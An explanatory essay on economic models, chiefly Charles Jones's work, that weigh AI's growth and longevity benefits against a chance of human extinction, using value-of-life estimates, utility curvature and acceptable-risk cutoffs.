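# Should a Richer, Longer-Lived Society Accept Less Risk from AI?

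## How economists compare longer lives with higher incomes

Artificial intelligence (AI) could make people much richer and speed up medicine enough to lengthen their lives, but many researchers think it could also kill everyone. A small group of economists has combined these prospects in a single calculation of how large a chance of catastrophe a society should accept in return for the gains. Most of their models build on work by Charles I. Jones, an economist at Stanford University who studies long-run growth. The models do not fully settle whether people should take fewer chances with AI if it gives them much longer lives.

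Economists have given roughly four answers. In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) argued that as people get richer, they come to care more about staying alive than about buying more, so a rich society may rightly give up growth for safety. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) found a large exception. If AI also cuts ordinary mortality, a serious risk of extinction can be worth taking, and in one central case halving mortality raises the highest tolerable risk from about 5% to 29%. A third view is that this exception may stop applying once lives are longer, because people who already have long lives have more to lose and less to gain from another gamble. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell hold that faster growth may be safer, because it shortens the time a society spends advanced enough to be in danger but too poor to pay for protection.

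### The price of a year

All of these arguments depend on an exchange rate between years of life and money. Economists infer one from how people trade money against small risks of death, using evidence such as the extra wages for dangerous jobs, the price of safety options on a car, and the sale of smoke detectors. They call the result the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut.

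The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Mortality Risk Valuation*, gives an example with 100,000 people. On average, each would pay $100 to lower the risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. In a group that size the cut prevents one death on average, and the group would pay 100,000 × $100 = $10 million for it. The VSL is therefore $10 million. Nobody in the example has priced a particular person's life, and the figure is no guide to what someone would pay to escape certain death. (Official practice is less settled than it was. In January 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026), the agency announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles, because the estimates were too uncertain.)

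Jones begins with a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $10 million for a 40-year-old American who might live another 40 years, or $250,000 for each of those years. The same calculation puts annual US consumption at about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth a little over six times what a person consumes in a year. The starting value of this multiple, v, is 6 in Jones's AI models.

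The estimate of six for v depends on the consumption figure, the VSL and how later years are weighted. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a newer consumption figure of $56,000, which would lower v to about 4.5 if the VSL were unchanged. But the official VSL has also risen. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) lists $13.2 million for 2023, and dividing that by 40 years and then by $56,000 gives 5.9. Dividing by 40 is the cruder step, because it counts a year at age 79 as heavily as the coming one. If people discount later years at 3% annually, the original $10 million works out at about $430,000 for a year lived now, and v would be nearer 11. Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, calculate the value of a year from income, leisure and the surplus people get from what they buy. In their example, a year of life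 for a man earning $45,000 at the peak of his career is worth more than $180,000, or over four times his income. Six is therefore a fair middle figure, but it is an estimate rather than a measurement.

A bigger worry is the size of the risks. The EPA's rules typically change a person's risk by up to 1 in 1,000 a year, while the AI debate is about risks of 1%, 5% or 30%. Jones multiplies $10 million by 1% and gets a willingness to pay of $100,000 per person, close to two years' consumption. At 10%, the same calculation gives $1 million, which most people do not have. A price per unit of risk is not enough for gambles this large. Economists also need a utility function, which describes how well-being changes as people get richer.

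### A utility function for life and death

A utility function assigns a number to how good a year is for someone who consumes the amount c. Jones uses

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), and in the special case γ = 1, u(c) = ū + ln c.

The parameter γ, the curvature of utility, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to half its previous level if γ = 1 (log utility) and to a quarter if γ = 2.

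Utility has no natural zero, so modellers can choose one. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, which keeps the arithmetic simple because a 10% risk of death then reduces expected utility by exactly 10%. But with γ = 2, the consumption term equals −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption, so the model would imply that everyone is better off dead. Adding the constant ū corrects this. In most of economics, adding a constant to utility changes no decisions, because the comparisons are all between levels of consumption. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, a 2007 article by Jones and the Stanford economist Robert Hall, made the constant central, because what people will pay for another year of life depends on the whole level of utility in that year.

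The value of a year follows from a simple trade. Suppose someone faces an extra 1% chance of missing the coming year altogether. The expected loss is 1% of u(c). A 1% rise in consumption, on the other side, adds about 1% of u′(c)·c, where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. The ratio of the two is

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c).

So v = 6 means that a person wants about 6% more consumption as compensation for a 1% risk of losing the year. To get v in terms of γ, note that u′(c) = c^(−γ), which makes u′(c)·c equal to c^(1−γ). Dividing u(c) by this gives

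v(c) = ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ).

In the log case u′(c)·c is simply 1, and v(c) = ū + ln c.

Jones measures consumption in units of today's American average, so c = 1 today, and chooses ū so that v = 6 at that level. With log utility, this requires ū = 6. With γ = 2, v equals ū − 1 at c = 1, so ū must be 7.

| Curvature γ | ū | v today (c = 1) | v when consumption doubles | v when consumption rises tenfold |
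|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 6 | 6 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 13 | 69 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6 | 25.5 | 649.5 |

These are multiples of consumption, which has itself risen. When consumption doubles from $40,000 to $80,000, the value of a year of life rises from $240,000 to about $535,000 with log utility, and to a little over $1 million with γ = 2. The three rows imply the same behaviour today but very different behaviour as consumption grows. Today, a person wants 6% more consumption to accept a 1% risk. Once consumption has doubled, that person wants 6.7% more with log utility and 13% more with γ = 2. Economists disagree about which γ fits the evidence.

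At low enough incomes, the function implies that life is worse than death. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, utility falls to zero at one-seventh of American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. With γ = 3, it reaches zero at about $11,000. Jones (2013), in a draft of *Life and Growth*, acknowledges this threshold but sets it aside as very low for plausible parameter values. These sums are not very low by world standards, and many people who live on less plainly want to go on living. Jones fits the function to an average American and applies it to higher incomes, so it should not be trusted to describe poor people's lives.

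### Why riches run out of value

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling of ū. The term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is negative and approaches zero as c grows, so u(c) rises towards ū but never passes it. With γ = 2, a year at today's consumption has utility 7 − 1 = 6. Doubling consumption raises this to 6.5, which is half of the most that any increase in consumption could add.

Leaving discounting aside, someone with 40 years left at today's consumption can expect 40 × 6 = 240 units. Unlimited wealth for those 40 years would raise the total to 40 × 7 = 280, the same as living 46.7 years at today's standard of living. Unlimited wealth is therefore worth less than seven more years of ordinary American life, and about three and a half years with γ = 3.

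Log utility has no upper limit, but it rises slowly. Consumption would have to grow about 400-fold to double the utility of a year from 6 to 12. A large enough gain in income can still outweigh nearly any risk for someone with log utility, but not for someone with γ = 2, whose utility from consumption has an upper limit. Additional years of life have no such limit in these models, because each one adds a full year's utility.

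### Mortality, discounting and the social planner

The simplest models describe length of life with a single mortality rate, m, the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes. If m never changes, the chance of still being alive after t years is e^(−mt), and life expectancy is 1/m. A mortality rate of 1% therefore gives a life expectancy of 100 years, and halving the rate doubles it to 200. A constant rate also means that people don't age, so a person of 90 is as likely to reach the next birthday as a person of 20. Hall and Jones call this assumption unrealistic and drop it in their full model, where mortality depends on age. It is still used elsewhere because it simplifies the calculations. Without discounting, lifetime utility is the utility of one year, u(c), times life expectancy, or u(c)/m.

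Most economists also give future welfare less weight than present welfare. The yearly rate at which they do so is the discount rate, here ρ. It works just like an additional chance of dying, and lifetime utility becomes u(c)/(ρ + m). The choice of ρ matters a great deal for the value of long lives. Take a fall in mortality from 1% to 0.5%, with consumption held constant:

| Discount rate ρ | Lifetime utility at m = 1% | Lifetime utility at m = 0.5% | Gain |
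|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 × u(c) | 200 × u(c) | 100% |
| 1% | 50 × u(c) | 66.7 × u(c) | 33% |
| 3% | 25 × u(c) | 28.6 × u(c) | 14% |

A person who discounts the future at 3% a year places little value on a second century of life, because it is so far off. Economists disagree on the rate. Hall and Jones choose about 1.7% a year to fit γ = 2 and a 6% return on savings. Murphy and Topel use the market interest rate, reasoning that people can borrow and lend.

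To extend this calculation from one person to a whole society, economists imagine a social planner who chooses for everyone to maximize a stated measure of welfare. In Jones's September 2023 draft of *The A.I. Dilemma*, the planner adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date and discounts the total. Births offset part of the discounting by enlarging the future population. Jones assumes a discount rate of 1% after subtracting the birth rate, and ordinary mortality adds another 1%.

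The planner faces one decision: whether to use an AI technology that will, with probability δ, kill everybody at once. If welfare without the AI is U₀ and welfare with it, provided that people survive, is U₁, the planner goes ahead when (1 − δ)·U₁ is greater than U₀. The highest risk that passes this test is the acceptable-risk cutoff,

δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁.

The more AI would raise welfare relative to its current level, the closer the cutoff δ* is to 1. If AI made no difference to welfare, the cutoff would be zero.

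Economists use a planner like this to work out what a given set of values implies, not to forecast what governments or AI companies will do. The planner's calculation treats losing 10% of the population for certain as exactly as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person's risk is the same in both cases. Jones points out that many people feel otherwise, and that their instinct could justify lower cutoffs.

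### Safety as a luxury good

These models took from research on health spending the idea that safety is a luxury good, meaning that people spend a growing share of their income on it as they get richer. Between 1950 and 2000, the share of American resources going to health care rose from 5.2% to 15.4%. Hall and Jones asked whether this was waste or a sensible response to wealth, and concluded that it could well be sensible. Each extra purchase within a year adds less to a person's well-being than the one before. As they put it, the choice is between "a third car, yet another television, more clothing" and another year in which to enjoy what one already has.

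In their basic model a planner divides income between consumption, c, and health spending, h, where health spending buys a longer life. The best division satisfies

h/c = η·v(c),

where η is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by 1%. (Hall and Jones write the condition with the elasticity of utility, which is 1/v.) With v = 6, an η of 0.03 would put the health share at about 15%, near the American figure for 2000. Let v rise to 13, as it does with γ = 2 when consumption doubles, and the share becomes 28%. Nobody's tastes have changed in the meantime.

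If medicine runs into diminishing returns of its own, η falls, and the best health share rises only if the value of life grows fast enough to outweigh that fall. In Hall and Jones's simulations, the best share passes 30% by the middle of this century with γ = 2, but slowly declines with almost logarithmic utility. The phrase "survival is a luxury good" is a little older than their article, which cites a 2000 manuscript of that title by Hammitt, Liu and Liu. Hall and Jones supplied the mechanism on which the later models rest, and Jones applied it to economic growth itself in the 2013 draft of *Life and Growth*.

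## The case for trading growth for safety as societies get richer

If people should spend a larger share of their income on staying alive as they get richer, they may also want a different kind of technological progress. New technologies raise incomes, but some also kill people. In a 2011 draft of *Life and Growth*, Jones lists radium drinks, thalidomide, lead paint, asbestos and cigarettes among the products that people first thought were safe. The draft opens with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even. Jones asks whether a society that keeps getting richer should at some point decide it has enough and stop taking such risks.

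In *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, Jones dates the paper's first preliminary version, titled "The Costs of Economic Growth", to June 2008. He lists the last revision as April 2013, three years before the article was published in April 2016. The detailed figures given here for both models come from the 2013 draft, which sets the models out in full, so the published numbers may differ in places. The conclusions stayed the same. According to the published abstract, Jones still finds that the best rate of consumption growth may be well below what is feasible, and in some cases zero.

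### Russian roulette

Jones calls the simpler model Russian roulette. One person lives in each period, inherits enough knowledge to consume c, and makes a single decision, which is whether to do research. With probability 1 − π the research succeeds and raises consumption by a rate g, to c(1 + g). With a small probability π it causes a disaster that kills the person, which leaves a utility of zero. Without research, consumption stays at c and there is no danger. The person therefore does research if

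(1 − π)·u(c(1 + g)) > u(c).

When g is small, growth adds about u′(c)·g·c to utility. Substituting this and collecting the terms in u(c) gives

(1 − π)·u′(c)·g·c > π·u(c).

The left side is the expected gain from consuming more, and the right side is the expected loss from dying. Dividing both by u′(c)·c leaves the value of a year of life, v(c), on the right:

g > (π/(1 − π))·v(c).

When the risk π is small, π/(1 − π) is almost equal to π, so research is worthwhile if the growth it brings exceeds the risk multiplied by the value of a year. The model's assumption that people live for only one period matters little. If the extra consumption lasts for the rest of a person's life, a longer life multiplies the gain and the loss by the same number, so the condition does not change.

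The growth rate and the risk are fixed, so the decision can change only if v changes as people get richer. With γ below 1, a society that once finds research worth the risk will always find it so. Jones sets ū to zero in this case, so v equals 1/(1 − γ) at every income. With γ = 0.5, for example, a year of life is always worth two years' consumption. If ū were instead chosen to make v = 6 today, later generations would be more willing to take the risk, because v would fall towards 2 as consumption grew.

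With log utility, v rises slowly but without limit, so it eventually becomes too high for research to be worthwhile. With γ above 1, v rises much faster and research ends sooner.

Suppose research raises consumption by 2% a year and carries a 0.1% risk of death. Research is then worthwhile until v reaches 0.02 × 999, or about 20. Today, with v = 6, people would accept the risk for about 0.6% more consumption, well below the 2% they get. The next table shows how long research stays worthwhile if v is 6 today in every case.

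| Curvature γ | v(c) | Consumption when research stops (today = 1) | Years of 2% growth until then | Chance of a disaster before then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 6 + ln c | 1.2 million | about 700 | 51% |
| 1.5 | 8√c − 2 | 7.5 | 102 | 10% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 3.0 | 55 | 5% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.8 | 29 | 3% |

(The condition without the approximation gives 2.9 instead of 3.0 for γ = 2, and a little under a million for log utility.)

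Jones is right that a society with log utility eventually chooses safety over growth, but on these numbers it does so after seven centuries, by which time a disaster is more likely than not to have happened. A society with γ = 2 makes that choice within a lifetime. The risk it tolerates also falls much faster. Both societies would accept a risk of up to 0.33% today in exchange for 2% growth. Once consumption has risen tenfold, the limit is 0.24% with log utility and 0.03% with γ = 2.

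When γ is above 1, the upper limit on utility also means that, for a rich enough society, even unlimited consumption would not justify the gamble. With γ = 2 and a 0.1% risk, the expected utility from research can never exceed 6.993, which is 99.9% of ū. A society that consumes 143 times as much as today already has that much utility without research. If the risk is 1%, a society reaches this point at only 14 times today's consumption.

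### Choosing how fast to grow

Roulette allows only two choices, and most societies have more. The main simple model in the 2011 draft is about what Jones calls speed limits. Researchers can introduce many ideas with little regard for safety, or fewer ideas under a strict standard. People live for up to two periods, and each generation chooses the growth rate when it is young. The chance of surviving into the second period is e^(−dg), where d measures how many more deaths faster growth causes. The best growth rate satisfies

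1 + g = 1/(d·v(c)).

As v rises, the chosen growth rate falls. In Jones's example with γ = 0.5, v stays at 2, and with d = 0.1 consumption grows fivefold from each generation to the next, but only 67% of each generation survives into the second period. With γ = 2 and v = 6 today, the same society would stop growing once v reached 10, when consumption was only 57% above today's. With log utility, it would stop at about 55 times today's consumption.

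This complete stop depends on the assumption that deaths rise in proportion to growth. Jones also tries a version in which they rise more than proportionally, so the first small amount of growth causes almost no deaths. Growth still slows towards zero, but consumption never settles at a fixed level, because a little more growth is always safe enough to be worth having. Jones therefore calls the prediction of constant consumption somewhat fragile and has more confidence in the prediction that growth slows.

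### Consumption ideas and life-saving ideas

Both simple models allow research to kill people but not to improve their health. In a 2013 summary of this work, Jones notes that US life expectancy rose from under 50 years to 77 during the twentieth century, while average incomes rose about sevenfold. The economist William Nordhaus asked friends whether they would rather have the health care of 2000 with the income of 1900, or the reverse, and concluded that the two gains were about equally valuable. This suggests that the models omit about half of the century's gains.

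Jones therefore built a second model with two sectors, one making ordinary consumption goods and the other making goods that keep people alive, including drugs, surgery, airbags, pollution scrubbers, lifeguards and warning labels. People are either production workers or scientists, and each group divides its time between the two sectors. A new idea makes every worker in its sector more productive. Finding ideas at a steady rate takes more and more scientists, so long-run growth depends on population growth, which the model holds constant. Jones gives both sectors the same production technology, so any difference between their growth rates must come from what people want.

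Life-saving goods per person, h, determine the mortality rate:

m = h^(−β).

If the quantity of life-saving goods, h, rises by 1%, mortality falls by about β%. Jones considers low values of β, between 0.10 and 0.25. With β = 0.25, halving mortality takes 16 times as many of these goods, and with β = 0.10 it takes about a thousand times as many.

Jones first supposes that the division of workers and scientists between the sectors never changes. Both sectors then grow at the same long-run rate, ḡ, which he calls the feasible growth rate, and mortality falls by β·ḡ a year. He then asks whether a social planner would choose to keep consumption growing that fast.

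The planner divides the workers according to a rule much like Hall and Jones's rule for health spending:

(workers in life-saving)/(workers in consumption) = β·m·V.

V is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of one year's consumption. Producing 1% more life-saving goods prevents β% of the deaths that would otherwise occur, and preventing each death is worth V, while producing 1% more consumption goods is worth 1% of consumption. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million and consumption is $40,000 a year, V is 250. With mortality of 1% and β of 0.10, the planner assigns 0.25 workers to saving lives for every worker producing consumption goods, or a fifth of all workers. With β of 0.25, the share rises to 38%.

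As the society gets richer, m falls and V rises, so there are fewer deaths left to prevent but preventing each one is worth more. If output doubles in both sectors and β is 0.25, mortality falls by 16%. With γ = 2, V roughly doubles in the long run, so the product m·V rises by 68% and the planner moves people into life-saving. With γ = 1.1, V rises by only 7%, so the product falls by 10% and the planner moves people out of life-saving. Jones's results follow from which of the two effects is larger, and they cancel when γ − 1 = β.

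| Case | Where workers and scientists go | Long-run consumption growth | Long-run growth of life-saving goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ > 1 + β | Almost all move to life-saving | Below ḡ | ḡ |
| γ = 1 + β | The shares settle at constant levels | ḡ | ḡ |
| γ < 1 + β | Almost all move to consumption | ḡ | Below ḡ |

With log utility, the two-sector model and the roulette model give opposite results. In the roulette model, a log society eventually gives up research because v keeps rising. In the two-sector model, γ = 1 is below 1 + β for any β above zero, so the society shifts towards consumption. The value of life rises faster than consumption, but not fast enough to make up for the fall in deaths as medicine and safety engineering improve.

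### How much slower?

When γ is above 1 + β, consumption goes on growing even though the share of people who work on it shrinks towards zero. The ratio of its growth rate to the feasible rate is

(1 + β(1 + k))/(1 + (γ − 1)(1 + k)),

where k is the long-run growth in income per person that the feasible path delivers for each 1% of population growth.

If γ = 2, β = 0.25, k = 1 and the feasible growth rate is 2%, the formula gives 1.5/3, or half the feasible rate, so consumption grows at 1% a year. The share of workers and scientists in the consumption sector falls by 0.5% a year. The loss of scientists lowers productivity growth by half a percentage point, and the loss of workers lowers consumption growth by another half point.

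This sacrifice lowers the level of mortality but doesn't make it fall faster. Mortality falls by β·ḡ, or 0.5% a year, the same rate as with constant shares. Compared with a society that always kept a fifth of its workers and scientists in life-saving, this one would eventually have 25 times as many life-saving goods per person and 55% lower mortality, but its consumption would fall further and further behind. The planner accepts this because utility is already close to its ceiling, while a life more than twice as long adds a great deal.

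Jones works out the ratio for twelve combinations of values.

| k | β = 0.25, γ = 1.5 | β = 0.25, γ = 2 | β = 0.10, γ = 1.5 | β = 0.10, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79% | 55% | 66% | 46% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 70% | 44% | 52% | 33% |

Consumption grows at between 33% and 79% of its feasible rate, with a mean of 56%. Over a century, growth of 2% a year multiplies consumption by 7.2, while growth at 56% of that rate multiplies it by about 3. In the 2013 summary, Jones puts the reduction in growth at 20% to 60%, slightly less than the 67% in the most extreme case.

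The mean of 56% is an average over the cells of this table, not an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. Every combination has γ of at least 1.5 and β of at most 0.25, so γ is always above 1 + β and consumption slows by assumption. If the true γ were 1.2 and β were 0.25, consumption would not slow in the long run. The table shows how strong the effect is if it occurs. Whether it occurs depends on how the value of life changes with income, and the evidence on that is mixed.

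These are also long-run rates, which an economy may take centuries to approach. To trace the path there, Jones simulates the model, choosing parameter values so that one simulated year resembles the present-day United States. The targets for that year are a v of 3.5, growth in income per person of about 2%, and a quarter of scientists working on saving lives. The best fit has γ = 2.7 and β = 0.60.

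When the simulation starts, 66 years before the present, nearly everyone works on consumption. This is partly because the utility function undervalues poor people's lives. With these settings, it assigns no value to a life lived on less than about a third of present consumption. By the present, the planner has 21% of scientists looking for life-saving ideas and spends 36% of income on life-saving goods. Consumption grows at 1.6% a year and life-saving output at 2.2%. Life-saving output grows faster at first because more workers join the sector, even though its technology improves more slowly than the consumption sector's. Because of this slower improvement, life-saving goods become more expensive relative to other goods for the first 130 years.

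In the long run, life-saving output grows at 3.2%, the feasible rate, and consumption grows at 1.3%. The share of the population doing research rises from about 10% to 28%. Jones presents these results as an illustration and warns against treating them as a description of the United States, whose health system may be far from what a planner would choose. The fitted β is also more than twice the top of the range in the table above. A higher β makes deaths fall faster, which would weaken the shift into life-saving, but γ is also high enough to prevent this.

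Shifting spending toward safety does not have to slow the growth of total income. GDP includes both consumption and life-saving goods, and each sector's growth counts in proportion to its share of spending. As spending moves to life-saving goods, GDP growth approaches that sector's growth rate. Long-run GDP growth equals ḡ in all three cases of the model. In the simulation, GDP growth rises from 1.9% to 3.2%, while consumption growth falls from 1.6% to 1.3%. A society that followed Jones's advice exactly would give up faster growth in other goods and services, but it could still report record GDP growth as hospitals, safety equipment and medical research made up more and more of its economy.

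### Why one society stops and the other only slows

In roulette, each further 2% of growth brings the same 0.1% risk of death however rich the society is, so the only way to remove the risk is to stop growing. Since v has no upper limit when γ is 1 or more, the expected loss from that constant risk eventually exceeds the gain from growth.

In the two-sector model, consumption ideas don't kill anyone, and their only drawback is that the scientists who find them could have been saving lives instead. Mortality depends on the level of life-saving goods and can keep falling while consumption grows. The number of scientists keeps growing with the population, so some can stay in the consumption sector even as its share of all scientists shrinks.

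Jones argues that adding life-saving research to the roulette model would not change its result. As long as the death rate is tied to the growth rate, preserving life still requires growth to stop when γ is high enough. Jones also admits that economists have little information about which model is right. The answer could easily differ between technologies, since the two-sector model fits a better kitchen appliance and the roulette model fits an experiment that might release a new pathogen.

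The practical difference between stopping and slowing growth therefore depends on how well a society can separate safe growth from dangerous growth, which can't be inferred from its utility function. If regulators can identify the few lines of research that carry most of the risk, they can restrict those and let the rest continue. If they can't tell in advance, every new idea carries some of the danger, and growth is better described as roulette.

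### Future generations

The planner in the two-sector model maximizes the expected utility of one representative person and gives no weight to anyone born later. Jones chose this to show that the results do not depend on concern for future generations, and says they would still hold if the planner had that concern. That seems right for the direction of the results, but caring about future generations can change how much risk is worth taking, and the change depends on the kind of disaster.

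In the roulette example, suppose the discount rate and mortality are both 1%, so that a living person's future is worth 50 years of utility at today's level. If births replace deaths, the future of everyone, living and unborn, is worth 100 such years for each person now alive. A selfish planner weighs a consumption gain that lasts 50 years against a risk to the same 50 years. If γ = 2, this planner stops research when consumption has tripled.

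If the planner also counts future generations, the stopping point depends on the kind of disaster. If disasters kill scattered individuals and later generations are born as usual, a new idea brings benefits for 100 years, while each death still takes away 50 years. Research is then worthwhile until v reaches about 40, by which point consumption has risen almost sixfold. If a disaster means extinction, it takes away all 100 years, the same period over which a new idea would bring benefits. The planner then stops research at three times today's consumption, as the selfish planner does. This comparison assumes that consumption would otherwise stay constant. If later generations were going to be richer anyway, extinction would be a greater loss, and the planner should stop earlier.

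Concern for future generations can be a reason to accept more risk when the risk threatens only individuals, because later generations can still use the ideas of those who die taking it. That reason doesn't apply to a risk of human extinction, which would leave nobody to use the ideas.

In Marginal Revolution's *Will all of economic growth be absorbed into life extension?* (2016), the economist Tyler Cowen offered readers a related choice between a society of patient, very long-lived people whose standard of living never changes and one where people die at eighty but living standards double every generation. With γ = 2, the ceiling on utility means that eighty years of unlimited wealth is worth only as much as 93 years at today's American standard of living. Anyone who lives more than 93 years in the static society is therefore better off than the richest possible person in the growing one.

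With log utility, which society people would prefer depends on when they are born. If people in the static society live for 200 years, each life there is worth 200 × 6 = 1,200 units of utility. A life in the growing society is worth that much only when consumption reaches about 8,100 times today's level, which takes 13 doublings. The first dozen generations would prefer longer lives, and all later generations would prefer growth. A planner who considers only people alive today would choose the static society with either log utility or γ = 2, while one who weights all generations equally would choose it only with γ = 2.

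### What the models leave out about extinction

Jones explains in the 2011 draft that the death rate in the simple models can apply to each person separately, so that a few people die and the rest carry on, or to the whole society at once, as an existential risk. The planner's condition is the same either way, but the outcomes are very different. With γ below 1, a society facing individual risk grows forever with somewhat shorter lives, while one facing existential risk grows until the disaster, which is certain to come eventually. With γ of 1 or more, the society stops taking the risk at some point and survives if the disaster hasn't already happened.

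In the two-sector model, the mortality rate describes only separate deaths. The 2013 version has the population growing at a constant rate however many people die. The 2011 version subtracts deaths from population growth, but they are still ordinary deaths. Neither version includes a catastrophe that kills most of the scientists, or everyone. In *when technology goes bad*, a survey of growth models with dangerous technologies, Matt Clancy points out that ordinary progress in this model doesn't make people safer but creates no new dangers either.

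That omission matters because the model implies that societies get steadily safer as they get richer. Clancy finds this hard to reconcile with history, since humanity has been able to destroy itself only since the invention of nuclear weapons. Americans have become much less likely to die in any given year, but over the same period it became possible for a single decision to kill hundreds of millions of people. A model that includes only the first trend can't show whether the second will outweigh it. Aschenbrenner later changed the assumption so that a larger economy is also more dangerous.

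Incentives also differ. Someone who buys a car with better airbags gets most of the benefit, so people will plausibly buy more safety as they get richer, as the model implies. Someone who pays to prevent a pandemic or an accidental nuclear war protects billions of others and receives a tiny part of the benefit. As their incomes rise, people may want much more of this protection and still not pay for it, unless governments do so on their behalf. Jones notes that existential risks could create this problem but sets it aside to study what an ideal planner would do. People buy health care mainly for themselves and their families, so the growth of health spending is weak evidence that societies will spend enough on preventing extinction.

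Economists also can't measure β for extinction. For ordinary deaths, they can compare decades of spending with decades of mortality statistics, but human extinction can happen only once, so there are no past cases to compare with spending on prevention. The figures of 33% to 79% are based on how ordinary death rates respond to health spending, and they can't simply be applied to extinction risk.

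Aschenbrenner writes in *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, on For Our Posterity, that Jones mostly applies the argument to health spending but that the mechanism may explain much more. The mechanism is general, since it requires only that the value of life rise quickly with income. But each of the two models covers only half of what a decision about AI requires. Research in the roulette model can kill people and its only reward is higher consumption, while research in the two-sector model can lengthen lives but poses no danger. A technology that might kill everyone and might also cut ordinary mortality fits neither model, because the same concern for staying alive is a reason both to avoid it and to use it.

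## The case for accepting AI risk now in order to live longer

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024) models a technology that could lengthen lives but could also kill everyone.

### An AI that only makes people richer

In the simplest version, AI raises growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries the same small chance of extinction. As in the roulette model, society should continue until v, the value of a year of life, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. If the risk is 1% a year, v can rise from 6 to 10. With log utility this takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the chance of extinction adds up to 33%. With γ = 2 it takes four and a half years, consumption rises by 57%, and the total risk is 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, the limit for v is 5, which it already exceeds, so society should not use the AI at all,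 even with log utility. Jones admits that he made up both risk figures, and with log utility the choice between them determines whether society should use AI for 40 years or not at all.

The second model doesn't need a figure for the risk. AI brings a single chance of extinction when society adopts it, and Jones calculates the acceptable-risk cutoff:

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

Welfare U depends on the growth rate g and the mortality rate m. When γ is above 1 and today's consumption is set to 1, welfare per person now alive is

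U(g, m) = ū/(r + m) − 1/[(γ − 1)(r + m + (γ − 1)g)],

where r is the discount rate minus the birth rate, which Jones sets at 1%. The first term is what the future would be worth if everyone always had the highest possible utility, ū. The second term is the shortfall that remains because people's consumption is limited. Faster growth reduces only this shortfall.

With γ = 2, ū is 7. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and mortality is 1%, so welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 350 − 25 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, the second term drops from 25 to 8.3 and welfare rises to 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Even immediate infinite consumption would only eliminate that term, raising the cutoff to 7.1%.

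### What longer lives add

Now suppose that AI also halves mortality, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The first term rises from 350 to 466.7, total welfare rises to 458, and the cutoff jumps to 29.0%. Jones gives these cutoffs:

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
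|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2, nearly all of the 29% cutoff comes from longer lives. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2%, the cutoff would still be 25.8%.

Jones's explanation is that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". To see this, hold consumption constant, so that every year of life has the same utility, u, and welfare is u/(r + m). The u then cancels out of the cutoff:

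δ* = (m₀ − m₁)/(r + m₀),

where m₀ is mortality without AI and m₁ is mortality with it. Neither γ nor v appears in this formula. Extinction takes away years of life and better medicine adds them, so there is no need to convert either into money. A gain in consumption counts only through the utility it adds, which is small for people who are already rich if γ is 2. With Jones's numbers, the formula gives 0.5/2, or 25%. In the full model with γ = 2, a cut in mortality from 1% to 0.86%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 116 years, is worth as much as infinite consumption.

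### Why caring more about the future can raise the cutoff

The cutoff also depends on r. With consumption constant, halving mortality justifies a risk of 12.5% if r is 3%, 25% if r is 1%, and 50% if r is zero. Surprisingly, someone who cares more about the future, and so has a lower r, accepts a greater risk of extinction in this case. Jones finds the opposite when AI leaves mortality unchanged. With γ = 2, lowering r from 1% to −0.45% then reduces the cutoff for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. When AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30.4% to 91.2%.

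The planner accepts a 90% risk mainly for the sake of the additional people who would exist with AI. A negative r means the birth rate is higher than the discount rate. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed when mortality falls, so AI makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. At that rate, half of the welfare in the future with AI comes more than thirteen centuries from now, when the population would be about a thousand times larger than it would have been without AI.

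Jones replies that the result does not need endless population growth. In a second example, the same number of people are born each year, everyone lives for a fixed number of years, and there is no discounting. If lives become twice as long, total welfare doubles, and a planner who adds up everyone's utility would accept a risk of up to 50%. But the population doubles too. If people had fewer children as they lived longer, and the population stayed on its old path, longer lives would add nothing to total welfare, because this planner adds up the utility of whoever is alive at each date, regardless of whether they are the same people as before. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the cutoff would then fall back to 4.9%.

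There is another way to defend the 29% figure. People alive today would calculate the same cutoff if they discounted their own future at 1% a year and ignored everyone born later. Their gain from longer lives doesn't depend on how many children anyone has. But they could not justify a 90% risk by halving mortality, because their cutoff would be 52% even with no discounting. So the case for accepting AI risk in order to live longer is easiest to defend when it is based on the interests of people who already exist.

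### Risky surgery

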